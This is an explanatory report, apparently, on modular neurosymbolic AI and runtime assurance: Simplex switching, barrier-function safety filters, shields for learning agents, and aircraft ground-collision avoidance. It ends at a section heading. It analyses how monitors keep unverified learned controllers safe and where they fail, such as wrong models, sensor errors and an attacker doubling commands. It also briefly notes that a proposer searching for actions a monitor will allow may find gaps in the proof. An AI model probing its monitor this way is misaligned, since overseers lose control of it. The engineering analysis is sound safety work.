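# Does Modular Neurosymbolic Design Make Advanced AI Easier to Oversee?

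## What does it mean to split an AI system into learned and symbolic parts?

Neurosymbolic AI is a family of methods that combine machine learning with explicit rules, logic or program code. Researchers have worked on such combinations since at least the 1990s, and interest grew again after 2020, when large language models proved fluent and capable but prone to stating falsehoods confidently. In modular designs, engineers keep the learned part separate from the rules, logic or code. For example, a neural network might propose what a drone or software assistant should do next, while a short program checks the proposal and can block it or take over.

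Much of the appeal of splitting a system this way is that it could make oversight easier. A neural network can have billions of weights, and no one can tell from them how it will behave in a new situation. People can read a short program and sometimes prove things about it. Advocates of the split therefore hope for monitors that engineers can verify, fallbacks that stay safe when the network errs, and interfaces that people can audit. Whether they get these depends a good deal on which parts of the system are learned and which are symbolic.

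### Basic terms

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that labels the objects in a camera image. A symbolic component consists of explicit rules, logic or program code with a defined meaning. Researchers disagree about how much counts as symbolic. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) count any computer program, including a tool that a language model calls. In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet exclude a language model's "chain of thought", the steps it writes out on the way to an answer, unless that text has a typed structure that a program can check or execute. The stricter definition is better for oversight, because a program cannot check prose that merely resembles reasoning.

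An interface is where information passes between a learned and a symbolic component. Chiatti and colleagues place interfaces on a spectrum that runs from a network's internal vectors, which people can hardly inspect, through natural language and graphs, to formal statements with a single meaning. A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. A contract for a camera system might assume daylight and a clean lens, and guarantee that any distance it reports is off by less than a metre.

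A specification is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. For example, it may require the system to reach a target within a given time or never to enter an unsafe state. A component is verified when someone has shown, by proof or exhaustive checking, that it meets its specification under stated assumptions. Verification differs from validation, which checks whether the system does what people wanted. A verified program can therefore still do the wrong thing if its specification is bad.

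Oversight, finally, covers the ways in which people keep track of a system and correct it: monitoring, auditing, intervention and human review.

### Four arrangements

One common design uses a neural network for perception and symbolic rules for decisions. In *NEUROSYMLAND*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a system for drones that must find a landing spot from camera images. A small neural network labels the regions in view as grass, water, roof, person and so on. Geometric code then turns the regions into a graph. Each region is a node with attributes such as flatness, each spatial relation ("near to", "surrounded by") is an edge, and both carry probabilities. The remaining steps use no neural network. Fixed logical rules give every region a hazard score and a safety score. The system drops any region marked as hazardous in even one of several consecutive frames, then ranks the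 rest by the mission's priorities. A language model drafted the rules and experts corrected them beforehand, so changing the policy means editing a rule, without changing the network.

In simulation, the system chose a touchdown point inside the human-marked safe zone in 61 of 72 scenes, while four rival methods did so in 37 to 57. One rival succeeded in 53 scenes, but the points it chose in those scenes were farther from obstacles, at a median of 159 pixels against the system's 120. The rules operate only on the graph, so a rule about keeping clear of people has no effect for anyone the network failed to label.

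Alternatively, the network can make the decisions and the symbolic part can block them. The learned part is then the proposer, the part that checks each proposal is the monitor, and the simpler behaviour that takes over after a refusal is the fallback. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. They keep the system safe while it runs instead of proving the proposer safe in advance. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a shield around an agent that learns by trial and reward. Engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually be true, and an algorithm generates the shield from it. At every step, the shield checks the agent's chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe, changing as little as possible. For example, if a warehouse robot chose to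 enter an occupied aisle, the shield might make it halt instead. In a variant, the shield removes unsafe options before the agent chooses.

When the output is text, a learned component can instead serve as a translator. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes an Amazon Web Services system that checks a chatbot's answers against a written policy. Before deployment, the system translates the policy into formulas in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for a class of automated logic solvers, and human experts resolve the ambiguities. During use, language models translate each answer into the same notation, and a solver checks it against the policy. For example, if a company grants parental leave after twelve months of service and the chatbot tells someone with nine months that they qualify, the solver can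 find the contradiction by calculation because both statements are formulas.

The solver is reliable, so the risk lies in the translation. According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), the system flags a doubtful translation as ambiguous instead of approving the answer, and it reached over 99% soundness in benchmarks, meaning it very rarely approved an answer it should have rejected. But even a correct solver returns wrong verdicts if the formulas misstate what the company meant. AWS's product announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), warns customers that the quality of the results depends on how well they define the policy.

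The remaining arrangement barely splits the system. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the robotaxi company's driving model, which engineers train end to end. Its parts exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning for a human reader. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which Waymo uses to validate the driving while the car is moving. The parts are not limited to exchanging symbols, which is good for performance. But because the readable outputs only supplement the embeddings, the planned path may depend on information in the embeddings that never appears in the list of objects, and a person who audits the list would not know.

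### The case for the split

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent argument for drawing these boundaries. They write about cars, drones and robots that contain foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as language models. They want engineers to ask whether the whole system stays within its limits instead of whether the model is good.

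Zheng and colleagues start from the premise that safety requirements, such as traffic laws, concern objects, distances and events rather than pixels. A model's high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that the whole car is safe, since information can get lost at each step between sensor and brake, and a series of individually plausible decisions can add up to a violation. Engineers also can't prove the foundation model correct, because it is too large and nobody can specify what "correct" would mean for open-ended tasks. Zheng and colleagues propose to focus instead on the parts for which correctness can be specified: the symbolic description of the scene, the contracts, the code that converts one representation into another, and the monitors.

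This places heavy demands on the interface. In their example, a perception component should output the label "pedestrian" along with the evidence for it, where and for how long it holds, how uncertain it is, and the conditions under which such labels are reliable. When those conditions fail, the component should report "unknown", so that the planner does not treat a guess as a fact. With such contracts, engineers can check each connection between components separately. If the perception component's guarantees cover the planner's assumptions, a local proof about the planner becomes evidence about the system. Engineers can also update the perception network without verifying the whole system again, provided they show that the new version meets the old contract and the other obligations at its interface.

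At runtime, the proposal separates "capability" from "authority". A powerful network can suggest any action, but its suggestions reach the brakes or rotors only while a monitor finds the safety conditions satisfied. Otherwise, a simpler verified controller takes over. This design is known as the Simplex architecture.

This is a research agenda and reports no experiments of its own. One of its recurring examples is the drone-landing system above, which shares an author with it. The step about updates needs the most scrutiny because it holds only if someone shows that the retrained network still satisfies the contract, and for a learned component that evidence will usually be statistical. Zheng and colleagues say that such contracts document intentions and are not formal guarantees. They also acknowledge that the scene description is an abstraction, and that if it omits a pedestrian, the planner's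 reasoning can be formally correct but wrong about the actual scene.

### Guarding a component or assuring it

Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, approach the same problem from the engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants. Their paper *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) contrasts two perspectives. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers seek confidence in the AI component itself, through careful training, fine-tuning, internal guardrails and examination. In the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, engineers trust the AI component as little as they can and surround it with simpler systems, some of them conventional enough to assure in the traditional way. The two perspectives differ in degree, according to how much a safety argument relies on the AI's own good behaviour.

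They prefer guards partly for statistical reasons. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failure is about even. Airliners must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, so showing this by testing alone would take a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Aircraft makers avoid this problem because they understand their designs. If they already have strong confidence that a system contains no faults, *n* hours without failure justify expecting about 10*n* more, and they can extend the claim each year as the fleet's flight hours add up. Nobody understands a large neural network in that way, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that this prior confidence has to come from some other part of the system. They regard proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI", which aim to prove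 that AI systems are safe, as speculative.

However, a guard needs to know the state of the world, and often only a learned component can supply that information. An unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace doesn't need one. A conventional navigation unit can locate the aircraft and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, so the guard contains no AI and engineers can assure it fully. Bloomfield and Rushby call this aircraft "assuredly guarded". They call a self-driving car "unassuredly guarded". Its guard may apply correct physics to every proposed manoeuvre, but it gets the positions of cyclists and pedestrians from a perception system that relies on machine learning, and "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model".

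Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks the ones that fail. A diagram would show this as a proposer and a monitor, but Waymo also calls the layer "AI-based" and says it draws on reinforcement learning, so the monitor is at least partly learned.

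Engineers could insist on a guard without AI, such as a simple collision detector that triggers emergency braking. They could verify that guard, but it would cover only some of the hazards (one study of human drivers' accidents used 37 categories), and it would brake hard even when a gentle lane change would be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby describe themselves as torn between guards with and without AI, and they prefer to layer the two. A guard that uses AI perception handles most problems smoothly, so the crude, assured backup seldom has to act.

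They also see less value in symbols themselves than Zheng and colleagues do. The expert systems of the 1980s were wholly symbolic, and they failed in part because rules that were reasonable individually proved inconsistent or incomplete together. They think combining such rules with neural networks "does not assuage" the assurance problems of either. The disagreement is fairly narrow, since both groups end up building a runtime guard. It concerns how useful a readable interface is when a learned component fills it in. Such an interface at least gives engineers a place to look for the error, though its entries may still be false.

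### What "more tractable" means

Whether a split makes oversight more tractable depends on several quantities, and they can move in opposite directions.

One is the amount that engineers must verify. Safety engineers have long tried to keep it small by separating the few functions that prevent harm from the many that do the ordinary work. That amount includes everything the safety claim depends on: the monitor, the fallback, the interface code, and whatever gives the monitor its information about the world. For the aircraft in its block of airspace, that means a navigation unit and an override. For the self-driving car, it includes a neural network, so the split reduces verification work much less than the diagram suggests.

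Some checks may have to be repeated when a learned component changes, which happens often. Waymo, for example, continuously retrains its models on new driving data. A proof about a monitor still holds for a new network if it assumed nothing about the old one. But monitors also contain thresholds, such as how much uncertainty to tolerate before intervening, and Zheng and colleagues expect engineers to set these by testing the actual system near its points of failure. A retrained network may fail at different points, so the thresholds may need to be reset. A change to the interface's vocabulary is worse, because several later claims may depend on it.

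The strength of the resulting claim matters as much as the effort behind it. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rough scale on which weak assurance supports failure rates of about 10⁻³, modest assurance 10⁻⁶ and strong assurance 10⁻⁹, and they suggest that existential risk would call for something like 10⁻¹². The scope of the claim also matters. A very strong proof that an aircraft will stay inside its airspace may not show whether it will hit something there.

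Finally, the split can reduce performance. The slowdown is sometimes small: in the drone-landing system, symbolic reasoning took only a small fraction of the processing time. The Amazon checker consults three language models to see whether their translations agree, which adds 5 to 15 seconds to a query. That delay is acceptable for a question about parental leave but too long for driving. Lost ability is harder to measure. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company's old modular design was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla replaced that design with an end-to-end network. Waymo has also merged many specialised modules into fewer, larger models, on the grounds that the old collection had become impossible to maintain at scale,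 though it kept the check on the finished trajectory separate.

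## How can a simple monitor keep an unverified controller safe?

Runtime assurance works because avoiding a particular accident is often much simpler than doing the job well. A rover may need a neural network with thousands of weights to steer through a cluttered building, but a monitor may need to know only the rover's distance from a wall, its speed and the strength of its brakes to keep it from hitting the wall.

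*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) is a tutorial on the method. A control loop repeats many times a second. In each cycle, sensors supply an estimate of the system's state, such as its position and speed, and the proposer uses it to choose an action. The monitor then calculates the state that action would lead to, and the motors and brakes carry out either the action or a substitute. The monitor uses only the proposer's output, so the proposer can be a neural network, a conventional program or a human pilot.

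### Safe now and safe later

A monitor needs to check more than whether the system is breaking a limit at this moment. The states that pass that check form the constraint set. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles an hour is in this set because it hasn't hit anything yet.

The monitor therefore needs a smaller set, called a safe set, of states from which the fallback can keep the system within its limits for all later time. A safe set is any set that lies inside the constraint set and is forward-invariant, meaning that if the system is in the set and the fallback is in control, the system stays in the set from then on. The safe set depends on the fallback as well as on the limits, so a car with worse brakes has a smaller safe set on the same road.

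Hobbs and colleagues work this out for a vehicle approaching a wall. The wall is at position 0, the vehicle is at a negative position *x*, and its speed towards the wall is *v*. It can accelerate at any rate *u* between −1 and 1. The constraint set is *x* ≤ 0.

Under full braking the vehicle takes *v* seconds to stop and covers *v*²/2 metres. It has −*x* metres available. While it approaches the wall, it can therefore stop in time only if *v*²/2 ≤ −*x*, or

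−2*x* − *v*² ≥ 0.

At *x* = −8, a speed of 4 is just recoverable, since 16 − 16 = 0 and the vehicle stops exactly at the wall under full braking. A speed of 5 gives 16 − 25 = −9. The vehicle hasn't reached the wall yet, but even full braking will only slow it to a speed of 3 by the time it hits.

The left-hand side of the inequality is a safety margin, usually written *h*. It changes at the rate −2*v*(1 + *u*). Full braking (*u* = −1) makes that rate zero, so a vehicle whose margin is zero or more can brake fully and keep the same margin until it stops. This is why the set is forward invariant. Gentler braking reduces the margin.

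### Switching to a fallback

The oldest way to use such a set is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), it was originally meant for testing complex new controllers on safety-critical equipment and for upgrading control software while the equipment was running.

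In Simplex, the monitor predicts the state one cycle ahead under the proposed action. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes through, and otherwise the fallback acts. Suppose the vehicle above is at −8 with a speed of 3.9, a cycle lasts 0.1 seconds, and the proposer proposes full acceleration. That action would put the vehicle at −7.605 with a speed of 4 after one cycle, and its margin would drop from 0.79 to −0.79. The monitor therefore blocks the action and the fallback brakes, so the vehicle ends the cycle at −7.615 with a speed of 3.8 and a margin that is still 0.79.

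Some versions use a buffer instead of a prediction. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, in which engineers multiply the fastest rate at which the state can change by the length of a cycle and shrink the safe set by that amount. The monitor then switches to the backup controller whenever the state leaves the smaller set.

Switching takes little computation, but it is abrupt. If control returns to the proposer as soon as the state looks safe, the system may flip rapidly between the two controllers, which engineers call chattering. Chattering can wear out motors and make a vehicle uncomfortable to ride in. One remedy is to latch the fallback, leaving it in control until some release condition holds.

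Simplex also requires a fallback with a known safe set. Engineers can rarely calculate all of it, so they certify a part and treat everything outside that part as dangerous. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the high-performance controller's freedom depends on how closely the certified region fits the full safe set. Their design builds the region at runtime to suit the context and switches among several fallbacks.

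### Changing an action as little as possible

A safety filter adjusts the desired action instead of replacing it. Most such filters use a control barrier function, which is a margin like *h* that must meet an extra condition. The definition in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) requires that, at every state, some permitted action keeps the rate of change of *h* at or above −α(*h*), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may therefore shrink, but the maximum allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all.

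In each cycle, the filter searches the actions that satisfy this condition for the action *u* closest to the desired action *u*_des, by minimising ‖*u* − *u*_des‖². If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

For the wall, with α(*h*) = α*h*, the condition is −2*v*(1 + *u*) + α(−2*x* − *v*²) ≥ 0. The table below uses a gain of α = 1 and assumes the proposer outputs full acceleration at *x* = −8.

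| Speed | Margin *h* | Simplex executes | Barrier filter executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 3.5 | 3.75 | 1 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Simplex doesn't intervene until the last moment and then brakes fully, while the filter intervenes earlier and more gradually. A larger gain would make the filter behave more like Simplex, so engineers can choose how much of the proposer's freedom to give up for smoother interventions.

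The margin's rate of change must depend directly on the action. If an engineer used the distance to the wall as *h*, its rate of change would be −*v*, which doesn't contain *u*, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. The formula for *h* must therefore include speed. The main difficulty is finding a function that meets the condition at every state, which amounts to finding a large set that the vehicle can stay inside with its limited brakes. A filter with such a function doesn't strictly need a fallback controller, but Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping one in case the solver finds no acceptable action.

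Filters can also stop the system from doing its job, since a robot that stands behind an obstacle for hours still satisfies every safety condition. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a controller that reliably reaches its target on its own may no longer do so behind a filter. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) describes how the system may instead settle at an unintended resting point, circle forever or drift off without limit.

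### Calculating in advance or simulating the fallback

Both designs need a way to check whether a state is safe. In the wall example, engineers can derive a formula for this once and store it, which Hobbs and colleagues call the explicit approach. Each check then takes little computation, but the methods for finding such formulas scale badly to complicated machines and often yield sets of safe states that are much smaller than necessary.

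In the implicit approach, the monitor simulates the fallback during operation, starting from the predicted next state. It accepts that state if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a small backup set that engineers know to be safe indefinitely. For the wall, the backup set contains the states in which the vehicle is standing still or moving away. For a spacecraft, it can be a set of parking orbits that use no fuel. Small sets are much easier to find than large ones. The drawbacks are extra computation in every cycle and prediction errors that grow with the length of the simulated path.

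Simulation also allows the use of an unverified fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), by Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, replaces the advance proof about the fallback with runtime checks. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the fallback suggests recovery paths, and the system stores the latest one that passed the checks. If the fallback later fails to produce a good path, the system follows the stored one to the backup set. Mehmood and colleagues proved this design safe and applied it to simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks. The aircraft avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

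Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tested all four combinations on the same problem in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*. A simulated spacecraft started almost 10 kilometres from its target under an aggressive controller that ignored two kinds of speed limit, one of which tightened as the craft approached. All four designs kept the spacecraft within the limits. The table gives each design's average computation time over 100 simulations, as a multiple of the fastest design's time.

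| Design | Relative time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 1.00 | Holds the craft at the limit |
| Explicit filter | 3.25 | Intervenes before the limit and never touches it |
| Implicit switching | 11.31 | Chatters |
| Implicit filter | 13.33 | Looks the same as the explicit filter |

Simulating the fallback thus took the most computation, even though it looked only five seconds ahead. Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit designs wherever engineers can define the set, and filters wherever the computer can handle the extra computation. Jäger and colleagues list chattering as a drawback of filters, while Hobbs and colleagues say that filters eliminate it. In Dunlap and colleagues' comparison, only a switching design chattered, but they tested just one smooth problem.

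The computation can take little time, even on old hardware. In *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) ran neural controllers and filters on space processors, which usually lag well behind ordinary ones. A small network and an explicit filter with six safety conditions together needed less than 20 milliseconds. One condition, another form of the wall formula, capped the approach speed at √(2*ad*), where *a* is the maximum acceleration and *d* the remaining distance. A discrete-time variant of the filter needed a different kind of solver, which is generally much slower and may fail to find a solution.

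### Shields for learning agents

Shields, like the one that halted the warehouse robot, apply the same idea to agents that choose among discrete actions, usually after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, calculate the shield by solving a game between the system and its environment. The environment may do anything that a rough model of it allows, and the system loses if it ever enters a forbidden state. The safe set consists of the states from which the system can always avoid losing, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of that set.

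One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second while a valve is open and flows out at up to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Combining the rules with the tank model gives a game with 602 states, which takes less than a second to solve. The resulting shield bars the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit follows from the rules without being written into them, since three seconds at the maximum inflow add 6 litres and bring the tank to 99.

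In a simple driving simulation, the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine, a shield enforced two rules about when to surface, and the agent's performance did not change. The agent learned from images of the screen, but the shield read the depth, oxygen level and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator, whereas a real submarine's shield would need sensors for all three.

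The computation needed to build a shield depends on the rules and the rough model, not on the size of the controller's network. But someone has to supply that model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the main downside. If the environment does something the model rules out, the system wins the game by definition. This convention is necessary because a shield can only be correct for environments that fit its model, but it means the guarantee lapses when the model turns out to be wrong.

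Training behind a shield doesn't necessarily teach an agent to behave safely. If the shield corrects unsafe choices instead of removing them beforehand, the agent may keep proposing them, so the shield has to stay on after training. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) reports an example from a simulated docking task. Some agents trained behind a barrier filter with no penalty for triggering it. With the filter off, they averaged 133 violations in episodes of about 162 steps. Agents that trained without the filter but were penalized for violations averaged 1.3 violations in much longer episodes.

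### Why the proof leaves out the proposer

The safety proof for Simplex is an argument by induction. Suppose the system is in the safe set at the start of a cycle. If the desired action would keep it there, the monitor allows the action, and the next state is safe. Otherwise, the fallback acts, and the next state is safe because the set is forward invariant under the fallback. The same reasoning applies to every later cycle. The argument for a filter is that every action it can output satisfies the barrier condition.

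This argument holds for any action the proposer suggests, even random numbers or commands from an attacker, so the proof remains valid when engineers retrain or replace the network. *Follow the STARs* (2025) contrasts this with methods that build the rules into training, which have to start again whenever the rules, the environment or the rewards change.

The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that people use over the internet, relies on this property. Strangers send in code to control a group of small robots. Checking each program in advance would be too difficult, so the laboratory treats them all as black boxes and puts barrier filters between the code and the wheels to prevent collisions.

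However, the proof covers only the stated limits. If a proposer requests full acceleration in every cycle, a good monitor will keep it safe, but it will still be useless at its job. Hobbs and colleagues regard runtime assurance as a supplement to confidence in the proposer, not a substitute for it. A proposer that retries or searches for actions the monitor will allow may also find cases where the proof's assumptions fail.

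### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues tested Simplex with neural networks on two physical machines. In both, a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into isolated parts) separated the network from the monitor and the fallback, so a crash or break-in on the network's side should leave the safety functions intact.

The first machine was a pendulum on a rotating arm, which the controller had to balance upright. The network had only 769 parameters, and the fallback was a conventional linear controller. Nesti and colleagues approximated the states from which the fallback could recover by an ellipsoid, **x**ᵀ*P***x** < 1, where **x** contains the two angles and their speeds and *P* is a fixed matrix. The monitor computed **x**ᵀ*P***x** and switched to the fallback when it reached 1. It returned control to the network only when the value fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid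 switching between the two. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, the fallback brought it back, and the network resumed control.

In 10,000 measurements, calculating that number took at most 0.4 microseconds, and choosing a controller took at most about 3 microseconds. The unverified part, the full path through the network and back, took up to 3.98 milliseconds of the 4-millisecond control period.

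The pendulum didn't meet the conditions of the proof, though, because its monitor checked the current state instead of predicting the next one. A single bad command could in principle have pushed the pendulum beyond recovery. Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction because time was short, their ellipsoid was a cautious estimate, and the problem never arose in their tests. They also sampled the edge of the ellipsoid in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no state from which the fallback failed. They acknowledge that sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

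The second machine was a wheeled rover in a corridor about 20 metres long and 2 metres wide. Its monitor used lidar, which measures distance with a laser, and did not use the camera. It defined three zones by the distance to the nearest obstacle. It capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone, and in the innermost zone it stopped the rover until a person acknowledged the stop. Nesti and colleagues set these values by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor, and they tested the forward zones by driving the rover at an obstacle at close to the top speed of 3 metres per second.

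When researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's commands, which raised the rover's maximum speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover weaved more, but the monitor slowed it in several places, and it reached the end of its route without an emergency stop.

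The attack also exposed a weak point in the safety argument. Nesti and colleagues had kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused needless stops in a narrow corridor. They accepted this partly because they assumed that the proposer, a neural network, could not output more than 1 metre per second. The attack made that assumption false. The rover still got through, but the reasoning behind its side zones no longer applied to that run.

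Two successful prototypes can't establish a failure rate, but they do give an idea of the engineering effort. The rover's safety functions took two processor cores, and the team had to divide the sensors and ports between the two sides by trial and error. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller would suffice, since the extra components can fail and give attackers more targets. By that standard, the pendulum didn't need a neural network, as Nesti and colleagues concede.

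### What the proof rests on

Because the proof doesn't rely on the proposer, safety depends on what the monitor relies on, including the model of how the system moves. The wall formula assumes that the vehicle can brake at 1. If a wet floor reduces that to 0.8, a vehicle at −8 with a speed of 4 needs 10 metres to stop but has only 8. The monitor still approves the state, and the vehicle hits the wall at a speed of about 1.8.

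Engineers can plan for the worst case by adding a disturbance to the model and requiring the safety condition to hold for every disturbance within a stated range. For the wet floor, this lowers the permitted speed at −8 from 4 to about 3.6, and the lower limit also applies on dry days. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that, under suitable conditions, a disturbed system designed without this allowance still stays within a relaxed version of the safe set, which extends somewhat beyond the intended boundary.

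The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the state. If the vehicle is actually at −7.5 when its sensors report −8, a speed of 4 looks recoverable but ends in a collision at a speed of 1. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that sensor signals keep arriving and stay within a reasonable range. These checks catch a dead sensor or an absurd reading, but they would miss a half-metre error.

Timing matters because the vehicle keeps moving while the computer works. At 4 metres per second, it travels another 0.4 metres if a decision arrives a tenth of a second late. The monitor on the pendulum therefore also checked whether the network's latest command had arrived on time. Implicit designs have a related gap because they test a simulated path only at separate points, and the path could break a limit between two of them. Testing at closer points can close this gap but takes more computation.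 Stricter limits at the tested points can also close it, but they make the system more cautious.

The fallback must also be available whenever the monitor triggers it, with working brakes and enough power, and it must lead to a state that is safe indefinitely. In the wall example, the vehicle reaches such a state by stopping, because it can stay where it is, but many systems have no equivalent.

Finally, a proof about one monitor may no longer hold once another is added. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) warns that giving every component its own Simplex design doesn't make the whole system safe, because the components interact. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with one monitor to keep it from hitting the ground and another to keep it inside its permitted airspace. If both are triggered at once, the aircraft may have to leave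 its airspace to avoid the ground. An integrated monitor could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it would take longer to build and cost more.

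## What has runtime assurance achieved in aircraft?

The best-known runtime assurance system in aviation, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards against the mistakes of human pilots. Hard turns in a fighter can make a pilot black out, and in cloud a pilot can lose track of which way is up. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA spent almost three decades on Auto GCAS to prevent such crashes. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in September 2014, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

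### Waiting until the last moment

Auto GCAS runs in the background while the pilot flies. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses precise navigation, data on the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy as usual. The pilot can override it.

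To wait until the last moment, such a system has to know how much height its own recovery will use. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give simplified equations of motion for a jet that allow a rough estimate. Suppose the wings are level and the aircraft dives at angle θ with constant speed *V*. If it pulls *n* g, then before it levels out it loses a height of

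(*V*²/*g*) × ln[(*n* − cos θ)/(*n* − 1)],

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres per second (about 560 miles an hour), a 5 g pull takes about 210 metres from a 30-degree dive and 750 metres from a 60-degree dive. Rolling upright first takes time, and in the steeper dive each second of delay costs more than 200 metres. Doubling the speed quadruples the height needed for the pull.

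Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, list the designers' requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last makes sense, even though it is the system's purpose, because pilots turn off systems that annoy them. In one study, a pilot thought a single mistake would probably be enough. Fighter pilots also dive towards the ground on purpose, so a cautious monitor would interrupt them constantly.

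Auto GCAS therefore acts only after a human pilot would have pulled up. It is rarely a nuisance, because a pilot who was awake and knew where the ground was would already have acted. But acting this late leaves little spare height if the map or navigation is wrong.

Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Hobbs and Li treat the pilot as a black box, which engineers can judge only by its inputs and outputs, and the monitor as a white box, whose workings they know fully. The system is evidence for the monitor and fallback, but it has never had a neural network as the proposer.

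### Counting the saves

Hobbs and Li credit Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, and the published figure has not changed since. In December 2026, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported a contract to install the system on Israel's F-16s and quoted the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. According to Aviation Week, the US Navy also plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

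Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots lives* describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over the same Nevada range about six months apart. The software took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other, and both pilots would almost certainly have died without it.

Other saves depend on a judgement about what would have happened without the system. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves on the F-22, which has a different version of the system, while Lockheed Martin counts one. Both include a 2020 flight over Alaska. A disoriented pilot had rolled the aircraft to 135 degrees, past vertical, and was descending at about 600 miles an hour when the system took over. It finished the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. In a disputed 2016 case, the system only sounded a warning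 and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The Safety Center counted this as a save because the pilot had been disoriented and would probably have hit the water or gone below the permitted height without the warning.

The count also leaves out crashes of equipped aircraft and needless interventions, so it isn't enough to confirm the claim in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes. Even so, saving a dozen aircraft is a substantial benefit for a software update. Two F-16 pilots died in crashes of this kind in the last two months of 2014, when the retrofit was just beginning, and the system saved two others within four months of its introduction. According to Air Combat Command, the research behind the Air Force's approval estimated a return of $65 in aircraft for every dollar spent.

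### Guardrails on a modified F-16

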